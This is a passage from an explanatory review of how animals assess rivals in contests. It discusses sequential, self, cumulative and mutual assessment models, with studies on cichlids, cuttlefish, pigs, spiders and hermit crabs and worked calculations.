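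In 1990, Enquist, Leimar and colleagues compared the extended model with data from fights between males. Leimar and McNamara call this application tentative and say it showed qualitative agreement. The fights divided into phases as predicted, with undemanding but uninformative displays first and more demanding, more informative behaviour later. The later phases appeared in longer fights between males of similar strength, so the prediction about early endings also held. Their summary does not list the prediction of constant rates among the successes.

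Qualitative agreement means that events happened in the predicted order and that differences between fights went in the predicted direction. It does not mean the model could predict how many times two particular fish would beat their tails. The short fights between unequal males are also weak evidence that the fish compared their strength, because self-assessment can produce the same pattern.

Daigle asked whether each phase tests a different quality. He weighed male *Nannacara*, timed how quickly each responded to an aggressive fish, and measured their stamina and top speed by making them swim against a current. He then staged fights. Across all the fights, winners and losers clearly differed only in weight. Winners were heavier in fights that ended during tail beating and faster swimmers in fights that ended during mouth wrestling.

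Daigle concluded that the fish assess body size early in a fight and physical performance later. If so, a single number is too simple a measure of relative strength, and the smaller male may still have reason to continue. But the results show only which fish won, and speed could help a male win a wrestling match even if neither fish assessed it. Males of similar weight are also more likely to reach mouth wrestling, so there is little difference in weight to distinguish winners from losers at that stage.

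### Convict cichlids, spiders and cuttlefish

Koops and Grant (1993) put the model to a harder test with a second cichlid species in *Weight asymmetry and sequential assessment in convict cichlid contests*. They staged contests between fish with weight ratios from 1.02, almost equal, to 4.86. The fish followed a consistent sequence of lateral display, biting, mouth wrestling and circling. Contests were shorter when the difference in weight was greater.

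Koops and Grant also measured how long each phase lasted when the fish went on to the next one. These durations did not depend on the weight ratio, which supports the model's more specific prediction that all pairs follow the same course until one fish leaves. Unequal pairs went through the phases no faster than equal pairs, but their contests were shorter because they stopped sooner. This is not conclusive evidence that the fish compared themselves with their opponents, since a fish that attended only to its own fatigue and injuries might also go through the phases on a fixed schedule.

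Two of Koops and Grant's results did not fit the model. The behaviours overlapped in time, although the model describes distinct phases. Noisy sampling should also produce some variation in contest length, even at the same weight ratio, but it could not account for all the variation they found. They still considered the structure of the contests consistent with the model's logic.

In 1991, Leimar and colleagues applied a version of the model that includes dangerous fighting to male bowl and doily spiders, which fight over females' webs. The webs are valuable because they are hard to find. According to Leimar and McNamara, the researchers successfully fitted the model's parameters to data on the fights, including whether one male was fatally injured or gave up. The model can therefore describe contests in which assessment sometimes fails to prevent a death. But fitting a model to fights that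 have already been observed is a weaker test than using it to predict new ones.

Some of the clearest evidence for mutual assessment comes from cuttlefish, relatives of squid that can change their skin pattern in less than a second. In the laboratory, male common cuttlefish showed each other a high-contrast zebra pattern, and the larger male made the smaller one retreat in 11 of 14 trials. If both males keep their faces dark, they are likely to start grappling or biting.

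*Dramatic Fighting by Male Cuttlefish for a Female Mate* (Allen, Akkaynak and colleagues, 2017) describes a chance observation of wild males in shallow water off Turkey. An intruder challenged a male guarding a female, and the two fought three bouts, lasting 14, 25 and 47 seconds. The researchers sorted 14 behaviours into three levels of aggression, from weak stripes and an extended arm up to biting and rolling.

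The two males used low-level behaviour about equally often, but in each bout the winner used more of the higher-level behaviour. This counts against the energetic war of attrition, a self-assessment model in which rivals match each other's effort for most of the contest. The males also escalated step by step, as the sequential assessment model predicts. In a study of giant Australian cuttlefish, males similarly matched each other at low levels of aggression, while winners did more at high levels.

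Allen and colleagues acknowledge that three bouts are too few for a statistical test. All three involved the same two males, which were about the same size. The intruder won the first two bouts and the original male won the third, within a few minutes. Their relative strength may not have changed much in that time. Motivation may explain the reversal. The original male had just mated with the female, and in earlier laboratory work reluctant males became more willing to fight after mating.

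### What limits assessment

An animal may have to learn from experience how to judge strength. Camerlink, Turner and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of experience on contest assessment strategies*, tested this on 316 young pigs that had grown up with their own litters. At ten weeks, the pigs met unfamiliar opponents in pairs. Some pairs differed in weight by less than 5 per cent and others by more than 20 per cent. Two weeks later, the researchers put just over half the pigs into new groups with four strangers each, which led to repeated fights. At 13 weeks, every pig met another unfamiliar opponent with a similar amount of experience.

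In the first contests, measures such as fighting time and bite marks increased with the loser's weight, while the winner's weight made no difference, as expected under self-assessment. The pigs that had spent time in the new groups showed the same pattern in their second contest.

The pigs with only one previous contest behaved differently. Before a fight broke out, their contests were shorter when the eventual winner was heavier, which suggests that the loser took its rival's weight into account. Once they were fighting, this relationship disappeared. A heavy rival can also shorten a contest by doing more damage, but that explanation is less likely before the pigs exchange bites.

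Camerlink and colleagues had expected more experience to make pigs better at mutual assessment. Instead, one fairly mild contest seemed to help, while repeated hard fighting was followed by self-assessment. But in the second contests, unequal pairs were the most likely to settle the contest without a fight, whether or not the pigs had been through group mixing. Experienced pigs may therefore still have made some comparison at the start, although very light pigs could also have left early because their own limits were low.

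Play fighting did not lead to mutual assessment either. Weller, Turner and colleagues (2020), in *The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests*, counted play fights among piglets before weaning and later staged contests between unfamiliar pigs, using 19 pairs that had played often and 19 that had played less. The frequent players relied on self-assessment, while the others' behaviour fitted neither self-assessment nor mutual assessment. Weller and colleagues suggest that play may teach a pig how strong it is, which it can learn without getting better at judging a stranger.

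Assessment also depends on what an animal can perceive. Many animals judge a difference in size relative to the sizes being compared. Green, Kelley and Caves (2025), in *The Effects of Proportional Processing and Multiple Opponents on Contest Assessment*, give the example of two rivals that differ by 2 millimetres. The difference is 40 per cent of the larger rival's size if they measure 3 and 5 millimetres, but only about 6 per cent, and much harder to see, if they measure 30 and 32 millimetres.

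If an animal's samples work this way, large rivals will need more exchanges than small ones to detect the same absolute difference. In the simplified example, the number of exchanges needed is inversely proportional to the square of the perceived difference, so two fish weighing 20 and 22 grams would need about 3.4 times as many as two weighing 10 and 12 grams. This matters less if the odds of winning also depend on proportions, because a difference that is harder to see would then have less effect on the outcome.

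Green and colleagues looked for an effect of proportional perception in male green swordtail fish. They put a male in a tank with a live female in the middle and a screen at each end. The screens showed animated males that were identical except in size. They tested 26 males with seven pairs of animated rivals, recorded how long each male spent near the larger rival, and compared seven statistical models of these times.

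The best model used only the average size of the two rivals and received 57 per cent of the total statistical weight, compared with 4 per cent each for self-assessment and for comparison with the larger rival. As the average size rose, males spent less time near the larger rival, and the males that spent less time there spent more time near the female. When rivals are present together, a male may therefore respond to the overall level of competition rather than to his own chances against one opponent.

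The experiment did not show that proportional perception affects contests, because models based on absolute differences gave similar results. The evidence that swordtails judge size proportionally comes from females choosing mates. The animated rivals also could not fight back, so males could not learn through repeated exchanges. An earlier study of contests between two male swordtails did support mutual assessment.

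Mutual assessment is less common across species than its advantages suggest. Massote, Palaoro and colleagues (2025), in *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?*, combined 80 results from 36 species. They found consistent self-assessment in species where fighting does a lot of harm, and no consistent strategy in species where it does little. They had expected mutual assessment where fighting is most harmful, since an animal that recognises a stronger rival can leave before it is badly hurt.

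Massote and colleagues suggest that costly fights evolve where a defeated animal loses much of its chance to reproduce, so it has to fight any opponent. This fits the earlier calculation that an animal should accept worse odds when it loses more by leaving. But Massote and colleagues had to estimate the cost of fighting from features such as physical contact and weapons, because few researchers have measured how fighting affects survival. They also counted a species as self-assessing if damage from the rival drove the loser to its limit. In such species, the loser's decision still depends on the rival's strength, even though the loser doesn't compare itself with the rival.

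Leimar and McNamara report that critics consider mutual assessment unrealistic for many contests. During a fight, an animal may learn mainly about its own condition or mainly about its rival's, and game theorists have not yet modelled either possibility. Animals may also change how they assess strength as a fight develops. Camerlink and colleagues cite a study of killifish that found mutual assessment in the early phases and self-assessment once the fish escalated.

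### Repeated meetings

In the sequential assessment model, each contest is between strangers. But animals that live in groups meet the same rivals many times, so what they learn in one fight can help them avoid later ones. Hall, Porter and Dawkins (2019), in *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game*, studied this by simulating two animals that play the hawk-dove game repeatedly.

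In each round, the animals dispute a resource worth 1. If both play dove, they share it. If both play hawk, the winner gets 1 − W and the loser gets −L, where W and L are what each loses by fighting. The stronger animal is more likely to win each fight. In the simplest version, an animal with an RHP of 3 beats one with an RHP of 1 three times out of four.

The animals do not know these odds at first. They estimate them by Bayesian updating, a rule for revising a belief in proportion to the evidence. If an animal starts by treating every possible chance of winning as equally likely, its estimate after w wins and l losses is

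(1 + w)/(2 + w + l).

It therefore starts at one-half and falls to one-third after one defeat and one-quarter after two. Against a rival that always fights, an animal gains on average from the next fight only if its chance of winning exceeds L/(1 − W + L). With W = 0.1 and L = 0.4, that threshold is about 0.31, so an animal that considered only the next round would fight again after one defeat and give way after two. If L were only 0.2, the threshold would be about 0.18, and the animal would give way after four straight defeats.

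Hall and colleagues compared a range of strategies, including ones that ignore relative strength. The most successful strategy was to fight for a limited period to assess the rival, then settle into a stable relationship without further fights. How long the assessment lasted depended on how harmful fighting was and how much the rivals differed in strength. When animals knew their odds of winning from the start, stable sharing evolved only if fighting did little harm and the rivals were similar in strength. In most other cases, one animal dominated the other.

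In a lasting relationship, an early mistake about which animal is stronger can persist. In the model, an animal learns only from fights, so its estimate stays the same once it starts to give way. Suppose the stronger animal has a 60 per cent chance of winning each fight and will give way if it loses the first two. It has a 16 per cent chance of losing both, after which it would keep giving way to a weaker rival. More fighting would make this less likely, but both animals would use more energy and risk more injury.

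These results come from simulations of a limited set of strategies, and they depend on the animals meeting the same rival again. An animal that cannot recognise individuals cannot use what it learned about a particular rival. Allen and colleagues report that common cuttlefish appear unable to recognise individuals, so they may have to assess the same rival afresh at each meeting. Hall and colleagues also assume that neither animal becomes stronger or weaker over time. But a stag's strength changes from week to week during the rut, so a rival that gave way to him at the start may have good reason to challenge him again by the end.

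## Spiders: giving up at one's own limit

Male orb-weaving spiders (*Metellina mengei*) fight over access to females' webs. They sometimes stop grappling and stretch out their very long front legs, as if to compare them. In field experiments, Robert Elwood and his colleagues found that winners were larger than losers, especially in the length of the front legs, so a male could have learned a good deal about his chances by comparing legs. Yet neither the winner's size nor the difference in size was related to how long or intense a fight was. Fights were longer and more intense when the loser was larger.

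If losers had compared leg lengths, they should have left sooner when their rivals' legs were much longer. Elwood and Gareth Arnott conclude in *What Are Animals Thinking when They Face Off?* (Scientific American, 2019) that the males could not evaluate each other and relied on self-assessment. Elwood's group had reported the same pattern in 1990 in amphipods, small shrimp-like animals whose males pull females away from rival males. Most biologists dismissed that result as an oddity. The zoologist Phillip Taylor later contacted Elwood because he had unexpectedly found self-assessment in a jumping spider.

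### Fights between jumping spiders

Jumping spiders have unusually sharp vision and can tell a rival from prey up to 30 centimetres away, so if any spider can judge a rival by eye, they should. Taylor and two colleagues collected males of the species *Plexippus paykulli* in Israel and paired 336 of them at random for 168 contests. They put the two males at opposite ends of a small arena, removed a barrier between them and filmed the contest.

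The males usually began by standing still, facing each other with their bodies raised. If neither left, they approached, lunged and flung up their legs, then pushed face to face. In the last stage they grasped each other and rolled about biting. Some contests lasted one second and the longest nearly 15 minutes. Only nine reached the biting stage, and two of the losers fled with bleeding legs.

In the 163 contests with a measurable difference in size, the larger male won 135 (83 per cent). Contest duration and escalation both increased with the smaller male's size, but the larger male's size had no significant effect on either.

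The researchers then formed 48 new pairs of males matched for size. Large pairs fought longer and escalated further than small ones, as expected if every male has a limit that increases with his own size. If males had compared themselves with their opponents, large and small pairs should have fought for about the same time, because the two males in each pair were almost equal in size.

The evidence has some gaps. A non-significant effect may still be real but small. The smaller male's size and which male saw the other first together explained only about a fifth of the variation in contest length, measured on a logarithmic scale. While the males stood facing each other, the smaller one was more likely to retreat if his rival was very large. This might be a sign that he compared himself with his rival, but either male could end this stage by advancing or retreating, so the rival's size could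 have affected the result through the rival's own behaviour.

Taylor's team suggested that judging size may be too hard even for these spiders, because they would have to correct a rival's apparent size for its distance. New Zealand's sheet-web spiders, which belong to another family, show a similar pattern. *Exaggerated Weapons In New Zealand Spiders*, published by Science Trends, reports that small males withdrew quickly and larger ones did not, whichever rival they faced.

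### What sets the limit

Two models published in 1996 describe contests of this kind. Mesterton-Gibbons, Marden and Dugatkin proposed the war of attrition without assessment, and Payne and Pagel proposed the energetic war of attrition. In both models the rivals differ and each animal's limit depends on its own condition, whereas in Maynard Smith's original war of attrition the rivals are equal and each picks its limit at random.

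An animal in the war of attrition without assessment knows its own strength but nothing about its particular rival. Mesterton-Gibbons and Heap (2014) explain in *Variation between Self- and Mutual Assessment in Animal Contests* that the animal's limit depends on both its own strength and how strength varies across the population. An animal that is stronger than most can expect its rival to leave first, so it has more reason to stay.

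A simplified calculation shows how such a rule can arise. Suppose that strengths range evenly from 0 to 1, that the prize is worth V, and that an animal of strength s loses K/s per minute, so that persisting does more harm to the weak. If stronger animals stay longer, any rival still present when an animal of strength s is about to leave must be stronger than s. Staying a moment longer is worthwhile only if V, multiplied by the chance that the rival leaves in that moment, exceeds the further loss. The two are equal at every strength if the limit in minutes is

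T(s) = (V/K) × [−ln(1 − s) − s].

With V = 10 and K = 1, an animal of strength 0.2 leaves after about 14 seconds, one of strength 0.5 after 1.9 minutes, and one of strength 0.8 after 8.1 minutes. When the last two meet, the contest ends at 1.9 minutes, as it would if the stronger animal's strength were 0.6 or 0.9. The weaker animal loses because its limit is lower, although neither has judged the other.

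The same animal should have a different limit in a different population. If strong rivals are more common, so the share of animals weaker than a strength s is s² instead of s, three-quarters of the population are stronger than an animal of strength 0.5. Its limit then falls from 1.9 minutes to about 1 minute.

In the energetic war of attrition, an animal's limit is the amount of energy it can spend. Briffa and Elwood point out that animals may differ in how fast they use energy as well as in how much they can spend. An animal that can spend 10 units and uses 2 a minute lasts 5 minutes. A rival that can spend only 8 units but uses 1 a minute could last 8 minutes, so it wins. Strength in this model therefore means how long an animal can last, which need not match its size or energy reserves exactly.

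If energy sets the limit, fighters may slow down as they tire. Male fallow deer jump forward and clash head-on less often as a fight goes on, which Briffa and Elwood consider compatible with self-assessment but not with mutual assessment.

Something must also stop small animals from adopting the limits of large ones. Taylor's team offered two explanations for their spiders. Displays may use so much energy, or build up so much metabolic waste, that a small male cannot continue. Or he may be able to continue but leave because most rivals are larger and fighting one would be dangerous. The second explanation is closer to the war of attrition without assessment, since it depends on where the male ranks in the population. The team did not measure energy use, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

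### Why an animal might not assess its rival

A weak animal could still save time and energy by recognising a stronger rival early. Mesterton-Gibbons and Heap modelled when this is worth the effort. In their model, every animal is either weak or strong and knows which it is. It also knows the share of weak animals in the population, λ. The probability that it mistakes a strong rival for a weak one is

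λe^(−aE),

where E is the total effort that goes into assessment and a is how effective that effort is. If half the population is weak, the probability is 50 per cent with no effort. It falls to 18 per cent when aE is 1 and to 7 per cent when aE is 2, so each further unit of effort brings a smaller improvement. Effort spent on assessment also lowers the animal's payoff.

Assessing a rival may also give the rival information. An animal reveals little by looking at its opponent, but in a tug of war it shows how hard it can pull, so a weak animal has to reveal its weakness to learn about its rival. Mesterton-Gibbons and Heap identified this trade-off as one reason some animals might do better without mutual assessment.

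Arnott and Elwood suggest that the mental demands of comparing oneself with a rival may also affect which kind of assessment an animal uses. Sea anemones, which have a simple nerve network, appear to use self-assessment, while cuttlefish use mutual assessment. Arnott and Elwood call this evidence tentative because nobody has tested the idea systematically.

### A pattern that appears without assessment

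Earlier researchers had concluded that males of two other jumping spider species compared sizes when they fought, because contests between unequal males ended at low intensity. In *The mismeasure of animal contests*, Taylor and Elwood (2003) showed that this reasoning was unreliable, because their simulated contests followed the same pattern without any assessment.

Contests can be shorter when the animals differ more in strength, even if no assessment takes place. In a simple example, each animal's strength is a random number between 0 and 1, and the contest lasts exactly as long as the weaker animal's strength. If the strengths are 0.3 and 0.7, the contest lasts 0.3. Over many such contests, the correlation between length and the difference in strength is −0.5.

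The reason is that when rivals differ greatly in strength, the loser must be weak. If they differ by 0.8, the loser's strength is at most 0.2 and averages 0.1. If they differ by 0.2, it can be up to 0.8 and averages 0.4, so the contests last four times as long on average.

The weaker animal's strength and the difference each have a variance of 1/18, and their covariance is −1/36, so their correlation is −1/36 divided by 1/18, or −0.5.

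Taylor and Elwood recommended separating the effects of the two animals' strengths. The following correlations with contest length show how this helps. They cover the example and a simple form of mutual assessment, in which a contest lasts 1 minus the difference in strength.

| | Self-assessment | Mutual assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in strength | −0.5 | −1 |
| Loser's strength | +1 | +0.5 |
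| Winner's strength | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The difference in strength gives a negative correlation in both columns, so it cannot show which rule the animals follow. The correlation for the winner's strength is positive in one column and negative in the other.

Under self-assessment, contest length correlates positively with the winner's strength, even though that strength has no effect on when the loser leaves. This happens because stronger losers stay longer and can lose only to even stronger winners. Researchers can remove the correlation by including both strengths in one statistical model, which estimates the effect of the winner's strength among losers of the same strength. For a loser of strength 0.3, a contest under self-assessment lasts 0.3 whether the winner's strength is 0.4 or 0.9. Under mutual assessment, it lasts 0.9 against the first winner and 0.4 against the second.

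Taylor's team had used this method on their jumping spiders. They also re-examined the two earlier jumping spider studies and noticed that contests between similar males had ended at every level of intensity, while those between very unequal males had ended only at low levels. Self-assessment predicts this pattern, because two similar males may both be large or both be small.

Male stalk-eyed flies, whose eyes are at the ends of long stalks, provide another case. An early study based on differences in size concluded that they compared stalks. Researchers later reanalysed the same data with the winner's and loser's sizes separate and, according to Scientific American, found that only the loser's size affected how long a contest lasted. *Contest duration* (2003), a commentary in Trends in Ecology and Evolution, called Taylor and Elwood's paper important and summarised their argument that self-assessment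 alone might settle many contests.

The method gives clearer evidence against mutual assessment than for it, because a stronger winner may also shorten a contest by injuring the loser, as in the cumulative assessment model.

### Learning one's own strength from past contests

An animal can stop when its energy runs out without knowing how strong it is, but it needs some idea of its own rank to leave because most rivals are probably stronger. Mesterton-Gibbons and Heap suggest that this information may build up in an animal's genes over generations, or through experience during its own life.

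Contests are one source of such experience. In many species, an animal that has won a contest is more likely to win its next one, which biologists call the winner effect. Similarly, an animal that has lost is more likely to lose again, which is called the loser effect. *The effect of brief or prolonged bouts of winning or losing male-male contests* reports that these effects persist even between animals that do not differ in fighting ability or motivation, so they are not just due to strong animals winning repeatedly.

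The Independent's *Spiders behaving badly* describes an experiment in which researchers trained spiders as winners or losers. Spiders that had lost several encounters tended to avoid further fights, while those with a winning record were less likely to back down. *Experience influences male-male contests in the spider Argyrodes antipodiana* (Whitehouse, 1997) also found that fighting experience affected later contests.

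Winner and loser effects vary in strength between species. Male copperhead snakes show a loser effect but no winner effect, and those with more than one earlier defeat lost even to rivals about 10 per cent smaller. Young blue-footed boobies show both effects. In a ten-day experiment, the winner effect faded but the loser effect did not.

The results of past contests may also contribute to mutual assessment. In *Male Pagurus minutus hermit crabs use multiple types of information in decisions*, Yasuda and Koga (2023) matched small intruders with larger males that were guarding females. To decide whether to give up, the intruders could use their own past defeats, their smaller size, the opponent's past wins and their existing rank relative to him.

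These effects complicate the jumping spider results. Taylor's team gave every male three practice contests before the main one, because most wild males would have fought before. Small males would have lost more of these, so they may have given up early in the main contest partly because they had learned to expect defeat. This would still be self-assessment, since the practice opponents were not the males they met later, but a male's limit would then depend on his experience as well as his body.

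### A model of winner and loser effects

Winning a contest might affect later ones by making an animal physically more capable, by directly changing its rules of behaviour, or by changing its estimate of its own ability. Perkes and Laskowski (2025) modelled the last possibility in *Bayesian updating for self-assessment explains social dominance and winner–loser effects*. Their simulated animals do not know exactly how large they are and revise their estimate after every contest.

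They use "self-assessment" for this estimate of one's own size, which differs from giving up at a limit without any information about the rival. Their animals compare their own estimated size with their rival's, which is a form of mutual assessment, but the main uncertainty is about themselves. On a scale of 1 to 100, an animal's first estimate of its own size has a typical error of 20, while its estimate of a rival's size has a typical error of 3.1.

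Each animal decides how much effort to invest, from 0 to 1, by estimating its chance of winning. It assumes for this purpose that both animals will invest 0.5. Size and effort then combine into a score,

w = 0.7 × (size/100) + 0.3 × effort.

The animal with the lower score can still win, with probability

½ × (lower score/higher score)^6.3.

Two animals with equal scores therefore have equal chances.

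Under these rules, an animal's belief about its own size can change the result of a contest. Suppose two animals are both size 50 and judge each other's size correctly. One also knows its own size and invests 0.5. The table shows how the other would do if it believed it was smaller, the same size or larger.

| Believed size | Effort | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.19 | 14% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 50% |
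| 60 | 0.78 | 81% |

An animal whose estimate rises from 50 to 60 after a win becomes much more likely to win again, although its body has not changed. An equal drop after a defeat has a slightly larger effect. Perkes and Laskowski also found a slightly stronger loser effect in their simulations, but the winner effect was stronger under other rules for choosing effort. They suggest such differences could explain why winner effects are stronger in some species and loser effects in others.

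### How a result changes the estimate

The animals revise their estimates by Bayes' theorem. After a win, the probability that an animal is of size x becomes

P(x | win) = P(win | x) × P(x) / P(win),

where P(x) is the probability it gave to that size before the contest. Sizes that made the win likely gain probability, and sizes that made it unlikely lose probability.

An animal learns more from a contest when the result is more surprising. For example, if an animal considers itself equally likely to be of size 40 or 60, and both rivals invest 0.5, beating a rival of size 40 raises the probability that the animal itself is of size 60 from 50 to 65 per cent. Beating a rival of size 50 raises it to 80 per cent, and beating a rival of size 60 raises it to 86 per cent.

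Perkes and Laskowski call this the discrepancy effect. They found it in simulations in which they made one animal win or lose a contest and then matched it with a new rival of equal size. They also found a certainty effect, in which a result changes an experienced animal's behaviour less than a beginner's because the experienced animal has already ruled out most sizes.

Recent results had more influence than earlier ones, as they do in real animals. An animal that lost and then won had a higher estimate of its size than one that won and then lost. The order mattered because an animal that had just lost invested less in its next contest, so a win despite this low effort was stronger evidence that it was large. If the evidence had been identical in both sequences, Bayesian updating would have produced the same estimate in either order.

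The model may also explain why some experimenters find that winner effects soon disappear. Simulated winners still overestimated their size on average after 100 further contests, but the error was by then so small that an experiment with an ordinary number of animals would probably miss its effect on behaviour.

In groups of five, the animals' estimates became more accurate as they fought. Smaller animals learned to yield sooner to larger ones, and contests became less intense. When Perkes and Laskowski prevented the animals from updating their estimates, intensity stayed high. Learning did not create a stable ranking among animals of identical size, because they correctly concluded that any of them could win.

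In Perkes and Laskowski's model, an unlucky animal usually recovered from early defeats. It could invest a little effort and still sometimes win, which gave it a chance to correct a low estimate of its strength. In an older model by Fawcett and Johnstone, animals could only fight or yield, and those that began to yield often learned nothing more about their strength.

The model shows that Bayesian updating could produce winner and loser effects, but not that it does so in real animals. Perkes and Laskowski chose the rule linking confidence to effort and did not test whether natural selection would favour it. Other forms of learning can produce similar results, so Perkes and Laskowski propose experiments that could rule out their explanation. Researchers could give animals different amounts of experience, arrange for them to beat rivals of different sizes, and match them with new opponents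 of equal size. If neither experience nor the size of the beaten rival affected the next contest, the animals would probably not be using Bayesian updating.

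## Hermit crabs: inflicted damage that looks like assessment

A loser that knows nothing about its rival's strength may still leave sooner when the rival is stronger, because the rival brings it to its limit faster. Hermit crab fights are useful for studying this problem because one crab does nearly all the hitting and the other decides how long to put up with it.

### Fights over shells

The European hermit crab (*Pagurus bernhardus*) protects its soft abdomen by living in an empty sea snail shell. According to *The role of spatial accuracy and precision in hermit crab contests*, crabs prefer certain kinds and sizes of shell, and the best size changes as they grow. A crab in an unsuitable shell readily attacks another crab whose shell is a better size.

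The attacker, usually the larger crab, grips its rival's shell with its walking legs, while the defender stays withdrawn inside for most of the fight. The attacker then knocks its own shell against the defender's in bouts of rapid raps separated by pauses. It may also rock the defender's shell, which appears to take less effort. The fight ends when the defender lets go of its shell and the attacker pulls it out, or when the attacker gives up. Edmonds and Briffa, in *Weak rappers rock more*, describe these fights as non-injurious, so any harm to the defender must be something other than a wound, such as exhaustion.

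Briffa and Fortescue, in *Motor pattern during fights in the hermit crab Pagurus bernhardus*, staged 133 contests between males. They gave the larger crab a shell half the weight it preferred, and the smaller crab a shell of exactly the weight the larger crab preferred. The attacker rapped in 83 contests, and the video of 78 was clear enough to measure. Attackers that evicted the defender rapped more in total than those that gave up, with more bouts and more raps per bout, but their pauses were no shorter on average.

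The successful attackers also swung their shells a shorter distance before each rap. Over the last four bouts, their swings became shorter, while those of attackers about to give up became longer. Briffa and Fortescue regard a short swing as a sign of skill, since a long one may waste effort, and they suggest that skill and vigour both decline with fatigue. Attackers with longer swings made fewer raps, but this correlation does not show that skill saves energy, because fatigue could separately lengthen the swing and reduce the rapping.

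### What makes a defender let go

Vigorous attackers might win for some reason other than their raps, such as a stronger pull. Edmonds and Briffa therefore changed the raps. In 45 fights, they softened the blows by putting a thin layer of silicone sealant on the part of the defender's shell that the attacker would hit. In another 45, they put the sealant where no raps would land. The odds of eviction were nearly five times as high when the raps landed with full force, although the estimate is imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 18.8). Defenders evidently respond to the force of the raps, and not just to an attacker's size or grip.

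Softening the raps also changed the attackers' behaviour. Among attackers that rocked the defender's shell at all, those with softened raps rocked it more, and the difference appeared in the first quarter of the fight. They did not rap any less, so tiredness probably does not explain the extra rocking. Edmonds and Briffa conclude that attackers monitor how well they are fighting, perhaps by feeling the impact of each rap. Existing models of contests had left out this information. An animal could use it under either self-assessment or mutual assessment, because knowing that a blow was weak does not tell an attacker how strong its rival is.

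Briffa and Elwood (2000), in *Cumulative or sequential assessment during hermit crab shell fights*, tested whether defenders also take their own condition into account. They tired some crabs before a fight by keeping them in water low in oxygen. Tired attackers rapped less vigorously and were less likely to evict their rivals, but tired defenders lost their shells no more often than other defenders. If a defender compared its own strength with the attacker's, fatigue should have made it let go sooner. Briffa and Elwood concluded that defenders instead compare the vigour of the rapping with a fixed threshold.

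They considered the results compatible with the cumulative assessment model, in which damage inflicted by the rival counts towards an animal's own limit, but not with the sequential assessment model. Even the cumulative model fits imperfectly, because one might expect a tired defender to have a lower limit and so reach it sooner. It fits only if low oxygen leaves the defender's limit much the same, perhaps because a crab that stays inside its shell does so little.

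Briffa and Elwood (2001), in *Decision rules, energy metabolism and vigour of hermit-crab fights*, measured lactate and glucose in the crabs' body fluid after fights. Lactate, which builds up during hard exertion, rose with the amount of rapping, and attackers gave up when it was high. Defenders tended to lose when their glucose, a source of energy, was low. Because the measurements were made only after the fights, it is unclear whether low glucose resulted from a long defence or caused the defence to fail.

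The two crabs therefore seem to follow different rules. The attacker stops when its own exertion becomes too much, as in the energetic war of attrition, while the defender's decision depends on what the attacker does to it. In 2009, Briffa and Elwood noted that nobody had yet modelled a contest with a different rule for each side.

### The cumulative assessment model

Payne (1998) introduced the cumulative assessment model in *Gradually escalating fights and displays*. The costs that count towards an animal's limit include whatever its rival inflicts on it, such as injury or extra exertion. In a simplified version, an animal can bear a total cost of L, its own actions use up c per minute, and its rival adds h per minute. It then leaves after

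T = L/(c + h)

minutes.

Suppose that L is 12 and c is 1. Against a rival that adds 1 per minute, the animal leaves after 6 minutes. If the rival adds 2, it leaves after 4 minutes, and if the rival adds 5, it leaves after 2. An animal with a higher limit stays longer, so one with a limit of 18 would last 6 minutes against the rival that adds 2.

Contests therefore last longer when the loser is stronger and end sooner when the winner is stronger. Taylor and Elwood proposed using these two effects to recognise mutual assessment, but here the loser assesses only its own condition.

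The winner's strength affects the contest's length only if stronger animals inflict costs faster. Briffa and Elwood point out that a winner may instead be strong because it can bear more cost. If the rival that adds 2 per minute could bear 40 instead of 20, the contest would still end after 4 minutes.

The two kinds of assessment produce the same pattern of contest lengths, but they differ in how much harm the loser avoids. Under cumulative assessment, the animal with a limit of 12 loses all 12 units whether the contest lasts 2 minutes or 6, because a stronger rival only makes it lose them faster. An animal that compared strengths might give up after half a minute against the rival that adds 5, having lost only 3 units. A short contest between unequal rivals therefore does not by itself show that the weaker one avoided harm.

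Under the model, an animal also has a reason to repeat a signal many times. *Why do animals repeat displays?* (Payne and Pagel, 1997) distinguishes three ways a receiver might judge a series of displays: by their average, by the strongest so far, or by their total. If three raps have forces of 4, 6 and 5, the average is 5, the strongest is 6 and the total is 15. A fourth rap with a force of 5 raises the total to 20. It leaves the strongest and the average unchanged, but makes the average a more reliable estimate.

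In the sequential assessment model, a defender responds to the average force of the raps, and in the cumulative model it responds to their total force. Edmonds and Briffa cite an earlier experiment with softened raps that fits the cumulative model, because the attackers that succeeded needed more raps than usual. For example, if a defender lets go when the total force reaches 60, an attacker needs 12 raps with a force of 5 but 20 raps with a force of 3.

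*The Decision to Fight or Flee* describes experiments on Mediterranean field crickets that also support the running-total explanation. When researchers disabled the mouthparts of both crickets, the fights lasted longer and escalated further. Blinded crickets won 98 per cent of their fights against crickets with disabled mouthparts. A blinded cricket presumably perceives fewer of its rival's threats, and a rival with disabled mouthparts can make fewer. But crickets with disabled mouthparts did almost as well as usual against unimpaired ones, although the same reasoning predicts that they should have lost more often.

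### Telling damage from information

The length of a fight cannot distinguish mutual assessment from cumulative assessment, but how the fight progresses may. The table shows Briffa and Elwood's main predictions for three models. The prediction that intensity may rise or fall between phases under cumulative assessment comes from Massote and colleagues.

| | Sequential assessment | Energetic war of attrition | Cumulative assessment |
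|---|---|---|---|
| Contest length when the loser is stronger | Longer | Longer | Longer |
| Contest length when the winner is stronger | Shorter | Longer | Shorter |
| Rivals match each other's behaviour | Inconsistent | Yes | No |
| Intensity within a phase | Constant | Constant, rising or falling | Constant, rising or falling |
| Intensity from one phase to the next | Rises | Not specified | Rises or falls |

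In the energetic war of attrition, the effect of the winner's strength disappears in a comparison of losers of equal strength.

Briffa and Elwood write that rivals should match each other's performance under sequential assessment, but they put "No" for this prediction in their summary table. Matching is therefore mainly useful for separating the energetic war of attrition from cumulative assessment.

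By these criteria, hermit crabs come closest to the cumulative model. The vigour of rapping can rise and fall during a fight, whereas sequential assessment predicts constant intensity within a phase. The crabs also do not match each other's behaviour, but this is weaker evidence because only one of them raps.

Researchers had also found that contests in shore crabs, house crickets, killifish and one species of jumping spider lasted longer when the loser was stronger and were shorter when the winner was stronger. Briffa and Elwood doubted that any of these species relied on mutual assessment alone. House crickets, for example, sometimes switch to less intense tactics during a fight, and losers appear to use more energy than winners.

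*How does the environment affect fighting?* suggests getting around the limits of these correlations by changing the conditions of a fight experimentally. In the oxygen experiment, low oxygen weakened one crab without changing its size or its opponent, so Briffa and Elwood could see whose condition affected the result.

### Does assessment require a comparison?

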